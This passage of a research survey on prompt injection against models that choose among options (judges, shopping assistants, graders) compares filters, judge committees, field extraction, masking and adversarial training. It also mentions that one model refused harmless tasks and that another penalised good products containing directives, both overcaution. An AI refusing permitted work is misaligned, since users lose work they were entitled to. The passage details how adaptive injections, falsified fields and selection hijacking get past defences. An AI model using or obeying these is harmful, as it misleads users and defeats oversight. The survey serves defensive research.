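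Warnings combined with markers stopped most of the résumé injections that Akdemir and Levy tested. In Subramanian's study, however, several of the judges followed a note to the evaluator despite a warning about such claims.

### Filters and committees of judges

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested defences for LLM judges against a machine-optimised attack. An attempt counted as successful if it changed the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its verdict in a comparison. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B.

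| Defence | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Rejecting text that a language model finds improbable | 58.4 |
| Filtering instructions | 63.7 |
| Moderating harmful content | 67.5 |
| All three filters | 42.1 |
| Majority vote of 3 models | 39.4 |
| Majority vote of 5 models | 26.8 |
| Majority vote of 7 models | 19.3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven points. The three filters together therefore did about as well as a committee of three judges, while a committee of seven did clearly better.

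Voting does not help if every judge has the same weakness. Seven judges that each failed independently 73.8% of the time would return the wrong majority verdict about 92% of the time. The committees probably worked because they combined models of different types, and an injection that misled one often failed on another. Maloyan reports that committees from a single model family were much less effective.

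An attacker who could test injections on the whole committee might do better than these figures show. If the search used only Gemma-3-4B, the other judges faced an attack designed for a different model. The models are also old. Maloyan adapted the defence results from an earlier publication, and the attack first appeared in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025).

Another way to detect an attack is to change the answer key and see whether the verdict changes. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare each answer first with the correct answer and then with a deliberately false one. An answer that contains no attack should pass only the first comparison. If an answer passes both, the verdict does not depend on the answer key, and the system reports an attack.

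The attack in this study was a reworded version of the question, submitted as the answer. GPT-4o accepted it 95.8% of the time in ordinary judging. With the second comparison, GPT-4o's F1 score for detecting the attack, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was also 95.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's was 56.4%.

A developer can't check a shopping assistant's choice against an answer key, but could ask the assistant for the worst product as well as the best. If it named the same product both times, something would be wrong. An attacker who expected this check could write a directive that applied only to the request for the best product.

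### Attackers who adapt

Most of the tests above used fixed injections, but a real attacker can revise a failed injection and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) automates this process for web agents. After each failure, the system resets the test environment. One component then analyzes why the injection failed, and another uses that feedback to rewrite it.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50%.

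These attackers had advantages that an ordinary seller may lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and they wanted to learn whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. A seller probably wouldn't train a model to promote a kettle, but could easily try a few dozen wordings on a public shopping assistant and keep the best one.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a program that checked replies before the user saw them, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

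A program can search a reply for a known password, but it can't detect a manipulated choice this way. If the assistant replies "kettle C", the reply looks the same whether kettle C is the best product or its seller planted an instruction.

A filter that removed every instruction would still let false claims through, and these misled the search agents in Chen and colleagues' tests far more often than hidden instructions did.

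## Does a more structured comparison help?

A structured comparison helps most when it keeps a seller's free text away from the model that makes the choice. In one test, a shopping agent received two numbers for each customer review instead of the review itself. An injection that had worked 31.7% of the time stopped working, and the agent shopped just as well. Breaking a choice into smaller comparisons protects much less, because the model still reads the injected instruction whenever it compares that product.

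### Four procedures that remove different influences

Suppose an assistant has to pick the best of five portable speakers, ranked from best (A) to worst (E), and E's seller has put a directive in its description. If the model reads all five descriptions at once, the directive can affect how it treats every speaker. A developer can limit this influence in four ways. The table covers the case where the developer extracts each speaker's fields in a separate call.

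| Procedure | What E's directive can no longer affect | What it can still affect | Model calls for 5 speakers | Model calls for 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each speaker alone | The scores of A to D | E's own score | 5 | 160 |
| Compare pairs in both orders | The six pairs without E | The four pairs with E | 20 | 25,440 |
| Extract fixed fields and have a model compare them | The text the deciding model reads, apart from E's values | The values in E's fields | 6 | 161 |
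| Extract fixed fields and have code compare them | The decision rule and the other speakers' fields | The values in E's fields | 5 | 160 |

Showing each pair in both orders corrects for a model's tendency to favour whichever item comes first. It doesn't correct for the directive, which is in E's description in either order.

Code applies the same weights to every speaker and cannot follow an instruction in a description, but its choice is only as good as the scores it receives. If a model scores each description and code picks the highest score, an instruction in E's description can still decide the outcome by getting the model to give E full marks.

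### Working through the five speakers

In the pairwise format, E takes part in four comparisons. If it wins each with probability 0.95 and the results are independent, it wins all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Suppose the developer counts wins and the model judges the other pairs correctly. Then E still ties with A on three wins if its only loss is to B, C or D, so its chance of at least tying for first place is about 0.94.

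The results are unlikely to be independent, because every comparison uses the same sentence and the same model. If the option with the directive beats A, it will probably beat B too, which would bring the chance of four wins closer to 0.95.

Now suppose the model scores each speaker separately and, without the directive, would give A through E scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4 out of 10. E wins if the directive raises its score to 10, but A still wins by three points if the directive raises E's score only to 6. With separate scoring, an injection therefore has to raise a product's score above all the others, which takes only a small increase when the products are close in quality.

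For the third and fourth procedures, the developer needs *typed fields*, each of which accepts only one kind of value, such as a whole number. Here the code gives one point for each hour of battery life and ten for each star in the rating, and takes off half a point for each pound of the price:

| Speaker | Price (£) | Battery life (hours) | Rating (stars) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 4.6 | 36 |
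| B | 50 | 15 | 4.4 | 34 |
| C | 64 | 18 | 4.5 | 31 |
| D | 44 | 10 | 4.1 | 29 |
| E | 66 | 8 | 3.6 | 11 |

No field accepts a sentence, so E's directive can't be entered, but a false battery figure can. If E's description lists 34 hours, E gets 37 points and wins. The developer could reject any figure above, for example, 24 hours, which would limit E to 27 points. But D would need only 18 hours to reach 37, and that figure wouldn't look suspicious. A range check is therefore less effective against a decent product, because it can reach a high score with a plausible false figure.

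The store can take the price and rating from its own records, so only the battery figure has to come from the seller's text. Extracting fewer fields from untrusted text reduces the number a seller can falsify.

### Pairs and separate scores under attack

Splitting a choice into pairs does not by itself protect against injected instructions. In the ranking tests by Yin and colleagues, one of the two injections worked better in pairs than in lists. In Subramanian's tests, some judges followed the note to the evaluator even though they saw each pair in both orders.

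Scoring candidates one at a time has also failed in some tests. In one by Vo and colleagues, an injected instruction made models overrate irrelevant passages. In the largest study of the format described here, Wanjura and colleagues had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers, one at a time. The rubric had five criteria, including structure and use of evidence, each worth 0, 1 or 2 marks. The researchers inserted a request for full marks at the beginning, middle or end of each paper. The request was either one sentence or a long paragraph stating that it overrode all earlier instructions. Each model graded every version ten times.

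The effect depended heavily on the model:

- Claude Opus 4.5 gave almost the same scores with and without the injection.
- GPT-5.2 gave slightly higher scores in some conditions, whether or not it used reasoning.
- Gemini 3 Pro raised its scores for the longer papers by more than 10 percentage points when the long injection came at the beginning or in the middle. At the end, the same text had no effect.
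- GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, raised its scores by nearly 20 points on average, and most of all when the long injection came at the end.

The average rise across the three newer model families was 2.6 points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10. Longer text had more than twice the effect of a single sentence on the newer models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

These results don't show that the rubric protected the newer models, because the researchers didn't also have them grade the papers without a rubric or compare papers in pairs. Opus 4.5 might have resisted in any format. GPT-4o mini's results show that a rubric and separate grading aren't enough to protect a weak model.

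It is also hard to tell from an average rise in marks how many decisions would change. If GPT-4o mini gave every injected paper two extra marks, a poor paper would seldom overtake an excellent one. If it instead gave full marks to 40% of papers that deserved 5 and ignored the injection in the rest, the average rise would be the same, but 40% of those papers would reach the top of the list.

Even a small rise can matter among similar candidates. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on hidden instructions in résumés, cites controlled work in which self-promotional injections reliably improved an applicant's rank when applicants were similar in quality and few used injections.

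The graders rarely showed signs of noticing the injection. The newer models mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials, and Opus 4.5, which resisted best, mentioned it in 0.1%. A developer who relied only on such comments to detect injections would miss nearly all the attempts.

A more detailed rubric might restrict the model further by asking whether a candidate meets each requirement. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes injections against a hiring evaluator of this kind. One type tells the evaluator to accept related experience as sufficient evidence for a mandatory requirement, without dictating the outcome. Text like this could change how strictly the model answers the rubric's questions, even though the questions are fixed and every answer would still be in the right format.

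### Large sets are hard without an attacker

Developers have another reason to break up a long list. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 options, of which exactly one was correct and none contained a directive. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of the tasks. In HotpotQA, the model has to pick the right passage for a question that requires several facts. In MIMIC, it has to pick the right diagnosis based on hospital records.

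| Model | Task | 5 options | 160 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 88.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 95.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | HotpotQA | 99.3 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | MIMIC | 98.5 | 77.5 |

With 640 options, GPT-5.4's accuracy on MIMIC fell to 49.0%. Pairwise comparison, step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism also became less accurate as the number of options grew.

The length of the prompt explains only part of this. When Lin and colleagues kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, average accuracy changed by less than seven points in either direction. The models also chose options near the start of the list increasingly often. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B picked one from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, although the correct answers could be anywhere. A product's place on a long page may therefore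 influence a model's choice as much as anything the seller writes.

The paper tests two remedies with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. Picking a winner from each of many small groups, then repeating the process with the winners, raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71.0%. Shuffling the list several times and choosing among the winners raised it to 76.5%. However, the paper also reports that shuffling averaged only 54.4% over five repeats with the same model, task and number of options, which would mean no gain. It doesn't explain the difference.

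Neither remedy has a published test with injections, but their designs suggest what would happen. The small-group method used 42 calls, which fits groups of five, with 32 groups in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. An injected candidate would have to win up to four rounds. If it had an independent 0.95 probability of winning each round, its probability of winning all four would be 0.81, the same as in the five-speaker example.

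Shuffling could make an attack easier, because a candidate needs to win only one of the shuffled lists to reach the final choice. An instruction that works half the time would succeed in at least one of five lists about 97% of the time, again assuming independence. The candidate would then have to win only once more, against a few others.

### Keeping the text away from the deciding model

Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023. One model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but can't act. In the basic version, the planning model can't see the quarantined model's output either, so it can't use what a review says to choose a product.

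To get around this, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. The researchers tested this in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, using 500 shopping requests that each had a target product. They added an injection to one of the target product's reviews to drive the agent away from that product.

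The undefended agent, built on GPT-4o, read the reviews directly. In the defended version, the quarantined model gave each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The agent received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

The defence cut the attack success rate from 31.7% to 0%. This rate is the share of target products that the agent normally chose but, after the injection, visited and passed over in at least three of five attempts. The agent completely fulfilled 21.8% of requests without the defence and 22.4% with it, so the numbers seem to have contained enough information for this task.

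Using the median score instead of the mean is a further safeguard. Suppose five reviews would get support scores of 9, 8, 8, 8 and 7 without tampering, and an injection forces one of the 8s down to 0. The mean drops from 8 to 6.4, but the median stays at 8. This works only while honest reviews outnumber tampered ones. There is usually only one seller's description, so the median can't correct for an injection there.

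The experiment left the descriptions unchanged, and the deciding agent still read the rest of the product page, so the defence would not have stopped a directive in the seller's own text. The injected text was an instruction to the agent to leave the page, not a request to the quarantined model for a low score. The result is therefore good evidence that numbers can block commands in reviews, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could falsify the numbers.

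In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to web pages. Their system replaces untrusted parts of the page, such as comments and reviews, with labelled blanks. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a blank, but must specify the type of answer, such as a date or a number within a set range. The system trusts a store's official product descriptions, but not listings from third parties that the site owner can't vouch for. A marketplace would therefore have to mask its sellers' listings.

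In tests on GitLab, a site for sharing and managing code, injections tried to make Claude Sonnet 4 take actions such as deleting a project. They succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning and never with masking. Masking should also stop stronger attacks of the same kind, because a date or a number can't contain a command. When the researchers deliberately left one dangerous part of the page unmasked, the success rate rose to 6%.

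Site owners can label which parts of a page to mask, and the researchers needed only 15 to 30 rules to do this for each of three large sites. A model can also infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that no injection can influence it. The model found every untrusted type of element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

### Where only the design argument exists

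These systems aim to stop an injection from giving the agent a new task, but a seller only wants to change the result of the existing one.

Nikolić and colleagues call this risk *selection hijacking*. In their example, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the masked project names, so it queries the quarantined model about each one in turn and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's project gets a false yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. The researchers found this case by assuming an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model's answers, so they have no success rate for it.

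One suggestion is to ask about every candidate and treat more than one yes as a sign of tampering. That might work when only one answer can be right, but it would be less useful for choosing a speaker, because several speakers can have excellent batteries.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the complete procedure in the speaker example. In its recruitment design, a separate model reads each résumé and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, or gives a score. A later step, which can be ordinary code, combines the results and returns the best candidates. An injection in one résumé therefore can't discredit another applicant. The paper argues for the design but doesn't test it.

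The researchers accept that instructions injected into a résumé can still raise its rank, and point out that an applicant could do the same with an impressive résumé. This is reasonable if the main worry is an agent that leaks files or sends unauthorised emails. For an employer, however, an undeserved top ranking is itself a harm. Hidden text also differs from ordinary exaggeration because a human recruiter who opens the résumé won't see it.

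Still, to win dishonestly by the fields alone, an applicant has to lie about years of experience, and a speaker's seller has to lie about the number of hours. An employer or a store can check those specific claims and hold someone responsible for them.

There appears to be no published test of a system in which a model extracts typed fields from product descriptions containing sellers' injected instructions and code then chooses the product. A number can't contain a command, but the system could still choose the wrong product if the extracted numbers are wrong. How often that would happen is unknown.

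### The extracting model also reads the injection

A false number can enter a field in two ways. The seller can write it in the description, or a directive can make the extracting model report a number that isn't there. A developer could catch many of the numbers that aren't in the description by requiring the model to quote the sentence it used and having code check that the description contains both the sentence and the number. This check wouldn't catch a false number that the seller wrote in the description, and a seller who knew about the check would put the number there.

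Fields that hold text offer less protection than typed ones. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a model turns documents into cards that record the subject, relationship and object of each claim. The model is instructed to extract claims word for word where possible and not to judge whether they are true. Part of a directive could therefore end up in a text field, and a false battery figure would get its own card. A separate audit step follows extraction.

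The software that reads a file can also introduce a wrong value before the text reaches a model. In an invoice from *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), a person sees $1,000 but a simple text extractor outputs 1,000,000. Both are valid whole numbers, so a typed field would accept either. In another example, the extractor outputs a security certification that isn't visible on the page. The paper's tool, PRISM, outputs what a person would see in all the examples. That would keep hidden figures in a speaker's description from reaching the model, but not visible ones.

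### What structure costs

In the main tests by Nikolić and colleagues, masking raised the typical cost of a task by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and on whether the task required untrusted text. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to read. Comparing every pair in a long list costs far more than masking.

More calls don't always take longer, because a system can run many of them at the same time. In tests by Lin and colleagues, 42 calls in small groups took 6.0 seconds, while about six calls with shuffled lists took 8.7 seconds.

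The fields can also omit something that matters. A speaker can have a low price, a long battery life and a good rating but distort at high volume, and the code can't account for that unless the developer has included a field for sound quality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that shoppers may not know which categories matter for an unfamiliar product, and suggest asking a model to propose some. The developer would need to ask before the model reads any seller's text, or a seller could influence the categories too.

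The loss can be large when the details matter. Jacob and colleagues also tested a GPT-5.2 agent that fixes software. Replacing the original bug report with typed fields cut the injection's success rate from 98.9% to 0%, but it also cut the share of bugs the agent fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%. The fields could give the type of bug and the suspicious lines of code, but not the person's written explanation. Even this set of fields took considerable testing to design.

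A developer can let some text through when a task needs it. On GitLab, the masked agent couldn't complete tasks that required a name or an email address from the hidden text. When Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model return text that the user had approved, the agent recovered all of its lost performance. The protection then depends on the user noticing anything wrong with the text before approving it.

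## Can models be trained to disregard instructions inside options?

Training makes a model less likely to obey an injected instruction, but most of the evidence comes from tasks other than choosing among options. In the one experiment on option injection, training cut a small model's attack success rate (ASR) on tool choice from 13.0% to 4.7%, but the test used the same 16 directives as the training. Newer methods are far better than older ones at resisting attackers who keep revising their text, but there appears to be no published test of them on competing options.

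### Learning from good and bad replies

Liou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two ways, using the four types of reply they had identified in *OI-Bench*. They treated replies that rejected or ignored the injected option as good, and replies that followed it or showed its influence as bad.

The first method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt x, where y₁ is the good reply and y₂ the bad one. It minimises

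−log σ( β [ log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set β, which scales the comparison, to 0.1. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good reply by 10 and lowers that of the bad reply by 10, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13.

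The data contained 7,312 good replies and 7,312 bad ones. The researchers put the injected option in a random position, so that the model couldn't succeed just by avoiding the letter E.

The second method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses rewards instead of pairs. Qwen3-8B wrote its own replies, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each from 0 (follows the directive) to 3 (recognises the directive as a trick and refuses to follow it). The grade did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Training made Qwen3-8B more likely to produce highly graded replies, while a penalty kept the model's behaviour from changing too much.

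The researchers tested both versions on 652 exam questions kept out of the training data, and on the tool-choice (ToolE) and judging (HelpSteer2) tests. The figures are percentages.

| Test | ASR: original, DPO, PPO | Accuracy without injection: original, DPO, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| *OI-Bench* | 18.3, 15.4, 14.3 | 73.3, 75.1, 79.3 |
| ToolE | 13.0, 8.7, 4.7 | 71.1, 71.7, 72.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 17.8, 12.2, 10.3 | 70.2, 72.2, 69.5 |

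On the exam questions, PPO raised accuracy with the injection from 73.6% to 77.0%. It raised accuracy without the injection more, by six points, which is why its accuracy drop looks worse than the original model's (2.3 points instead of −0.3).

The gain in ordinary accuracy is odd because the reward did not depend on correctness. It may come from another part of the reward, which added a small bonus for written reasoning and subtracted a full point when there was none. Models often answer a question better when they work through it. If PPO mainly trained Qwen3-8B to reason more, that may also explain some of the fall in ASR.

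On the judging test, the instructions may have had little remaining effect after PPO training. About a tenth of correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 seem to change regardless of what the third option contains, and PPO's ASR of 10.3% is close to that background rate. Adoption rates for the trained models would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

### New questions, old directives

The held-out questions used the same 16 directives as the training questions, so the model may have learned to recognise those texts rather than instructions inside options in general. Training on three of the four families of directive and testing on the fourth would be a harder test. The researchers trained only one model, with 8 billion parameters. They didn't report how the trained versions performed when the injection was in one of the first four places, where the original model had done worse.

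The injected option in *OI-Bench* is always wrong, so rewarding a model for rejecting it could teach the model to avoid any option that contains a directive. This is a more serious problem for practical use, because the model would then penalise good products too, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the earbuds.

### What happened to attention

In Qwen3-8B's deep layers, PPO reduced the extra attention to the injected option, E, across many attention heads, while DPO left that extra attention concentrated in fewer heads. Training also changed attention to options A to D.

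This doesn't show that attending less to E makes the model resist, because a model that chooses E less often also copies out its text less often. To test whether attention is the cause, the researchers would have to reduce attention to E in the original model, or restore it in the trained one, and see whether the answers changed.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, ran a test of that kind on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce harmful material. They measured how their training had shifted Qwen3-8B's internal activity and added the same shift to the untrained model. When the shift was large enough, it refused almost all the jailbreaks. Subtracting the shift from the trained model made that model comply with most of them.

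### Ranks and channels

Earlier training methods tried to teach models to rank instructions by who gave them. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed teaching this "instruction hierarchy" by training models on conflicting instructions. This helps little in an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, because the options are part of the user's message and so have the same rank as the user's own instructions.

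Another method, StruQ, gives untrusted data its own message type. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how StruQ's successor, Meta-SecAlign, trains a model to respect that separation. The developer plants a second request in the data message, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer a good reply over a bad one. The good reply is what the original model writes when the planted request is absent, and the bad reply is its answer to the planted request.

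Separate channels suit a comparison fairly well, since a shopping assistant could receive every listing as data and only the shopper's request as an instruction. But the assistant still has to read the listings closely. Chen and colleagues' training data teaches a model to ignore injected text, which they distinguish from processing instruction-like text as information without obeying it. An assistant comparing kettles needs to do both, because an honest listing may contain descaling instructions.

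### SecPO: training against an attacker that adapts

Meta-SecAlign stops most fixed injections but almost none from an attacker who can keep trying. *SecPO*, from October 2026, changes the attacks used in training and the standard for judging progress during training.

The training attack works as follows:

1. The developer plants a request in the data, as before.
2. An attacker model proposes eight versions of it, and the model in training answers each one.
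3. A judge model scores how far each answer follows the planted request, and the best version goes into the next round.
4. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the version that worked best.

The attacker always faces the latest version of the model, so it has to look for new weaknesses as training removes old ones.

The second change is to the input given to π₀, the original model in the DPO formula. DPO compares the model in training with π₀ when both are given the same injected text, and π₀ is easy to hijack. SecPO gives π₀ the clean text instead.

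In an invented example, the original model favours the attacker's reply by 30 units of log-probability with the injection, and the right reply by 50 without it. After some training, the new model favours the right reply by 10 despite the injection. DPO compares this with the original model's result with the injection, a gain of 40, so the next correction has a strength of σ(−4), about 2% of the maximum, and training almost stops. SecPO compares it with the original model's result without the injection, a shortfall of 40, so training continues at a strength of σ(4), or 98%.

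The table shows the remaining ASRs in per cent. Where the attacker had several attempts, one success was enough.

| Model and attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed texts | 98.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 89.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.7 | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fixed texts | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
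| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tool-using agent, 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |

The genetic search combines and alters earlier injections, and the trained attacker is a model trained to write them. SecPO's training included neither method. The researchers trained Qwen on injections saved from the Llama run to save computing time. The stronger injections alone lowered Qwen's ASR under genetic search from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new standard of comparison lowered it to 13.3%.

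Training barely changed ordinary performance on the researchers' own measures. Average scores on six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. However, the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning for training and testing. With reasoning on, the undefended Qwen scored three points higher on a set of hard science questions, so a developer who copies this setup gives up some of the model's ability.

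The average cost of a successful attack on the agent also rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That would still be cheap for a seller who wanted the top place in a popular shopping assistant.

None of the reported tests had a model choose among options containing instructions. The closest evidence comes from 481 agent cases in which the injected instruction concerned the user's own task, such as a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Attacks succeeded in 12.3% of these cases with SecPO, compared with 58.8% for the undefended model. In the benchmark's other 1,357 cases, the rate with SecPO works out to about 6%. An instruction to choose a certain kettle also concerns the user's own task, so 12.3% is probably a better guide than 6%.

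Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's task, as one of Nasr and colleagues' successful injections had.

### Activation consistency: matching the model's internal state

DPO is awkward to use with reasoning models because it has to learn from replies that may be thousands of tokens long. Activation consistency training, which Shah and colleagues applied to injections in May 2026, uses hidden states instead of replies. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

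The method uses two versions of a prompt, one clean and one with an injection. Both end with the same few tokens, typically about six, which close the user's message and open the model's reply. Training minimises

Σ ‖h(injected) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is a hidden state of the model in training, h₀ is the matching state of the original model, and the sum covers those last tokens at every layer. The aim is for the model to begin its reply in the same state as if the injection were absent. Training used 500 prompts with injections, and 500 harmless ones to preserve ordinary performance.

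Shah and colleagues then trained a separate small attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker wrote eight injections for each of 108 tasks, and an attack succeeded if any of the eight made the reply begin with a specified word. These are the results in per cent, before and after training. MMLU is the test of factual knowledge that *OI-Bench* also draws on.

| Model | Adaptive ASR | MMLU accuracy | Classification accuracy |
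|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0, 63.0 | 60.9, 58.9 | 80.0, 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3, 59.3 | 80.3, 76.8 | 81.2, 80.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9, 49.5 | 75.9, 73.3 | 69.6, 66.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0, 37.0 | 83.1, 74.9 | 88.8, 72.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0, 96.3 | 69.6, 67.8 | 90.3, 89.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B became the hardest to attack, but its ordinary performance also fell the most. Gemma hardly improved, and another table in the paper lists its attack success rate (ASR) after training as 100%. The method looked much better against fixed injections, where Qwen3-8B's average ASR on three benchmarks fell from between 45% and 74% to less than 3%.

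These rates are higher than SecPO's even though the attacker had far fewer attempts. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and attackers differed, and Shah and colleagues didn't train against an adapting attacker.

Of their tests, the classification test is the closest to a choice among options. The model picks a label for a text from a fixed set, and the injection is in the text. The labels contain no instructions and nobody gains when the model picks one, so the test doesn't show how the model would choose among rival listings.

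The study may also help explain the modest DPO results in *OI-Bench*. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on full replies, including the reasoning, fixed injections still worked 21% to 57% of the time. They note that the method was designed for models that don't reason.

### Developers' own figures

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison from Anthropic's July card. In the security firm Gray Swan's test of indirect injections, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

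OpenAI reports a much lower figure for Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an August update to the GPT-5.6 card gives an average ASR of 3.77% for injections in tools and outside content. The two tests differ, and the number of attempts may too, so neither figure shows that the other is wrong. Both companies have since released newer models.

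Such figures can reflect added safeguards as well as training. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attack attempts against a browser agent succeeded without added safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on a browser agent succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That result is for Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may partly explain it.

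Resistance can also make a model less useful in ways that the success rates don't measure. On a benchmark of changing agent tasks, Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the work, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, partly because Opus 5 refused harmless tasks.

### A harmful action or a biased choice

Most of these tests count an attack as successful when an agent does something the attacker wants and the user didn't ask for. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 groups prompt injection with the misuse of coding and computer-using agents. An earlier Anthropic post on browser agents listed actions an attacker might exploit, such as filling in forms and downloading files, but a recommendation can be biased without any of these actions.

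A low score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a model chooses fairly. Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 8.1% on the agent benchmark with the diagnosis case, yet it recommended the earbuds far less often when one review contained a directive. An agent test would count that as successful resistance, because the model didn't follow the directive.

SecPO and activation consistency training could both be adapted to this problem, because each already trains a model to match its own behaviour on clean text. For a choice among kettles, the target would be the model's choice from the same listings without the directive. If the kettle with the directive was the best, the model would still learn to choose it. No one appears to have published such an experiment.
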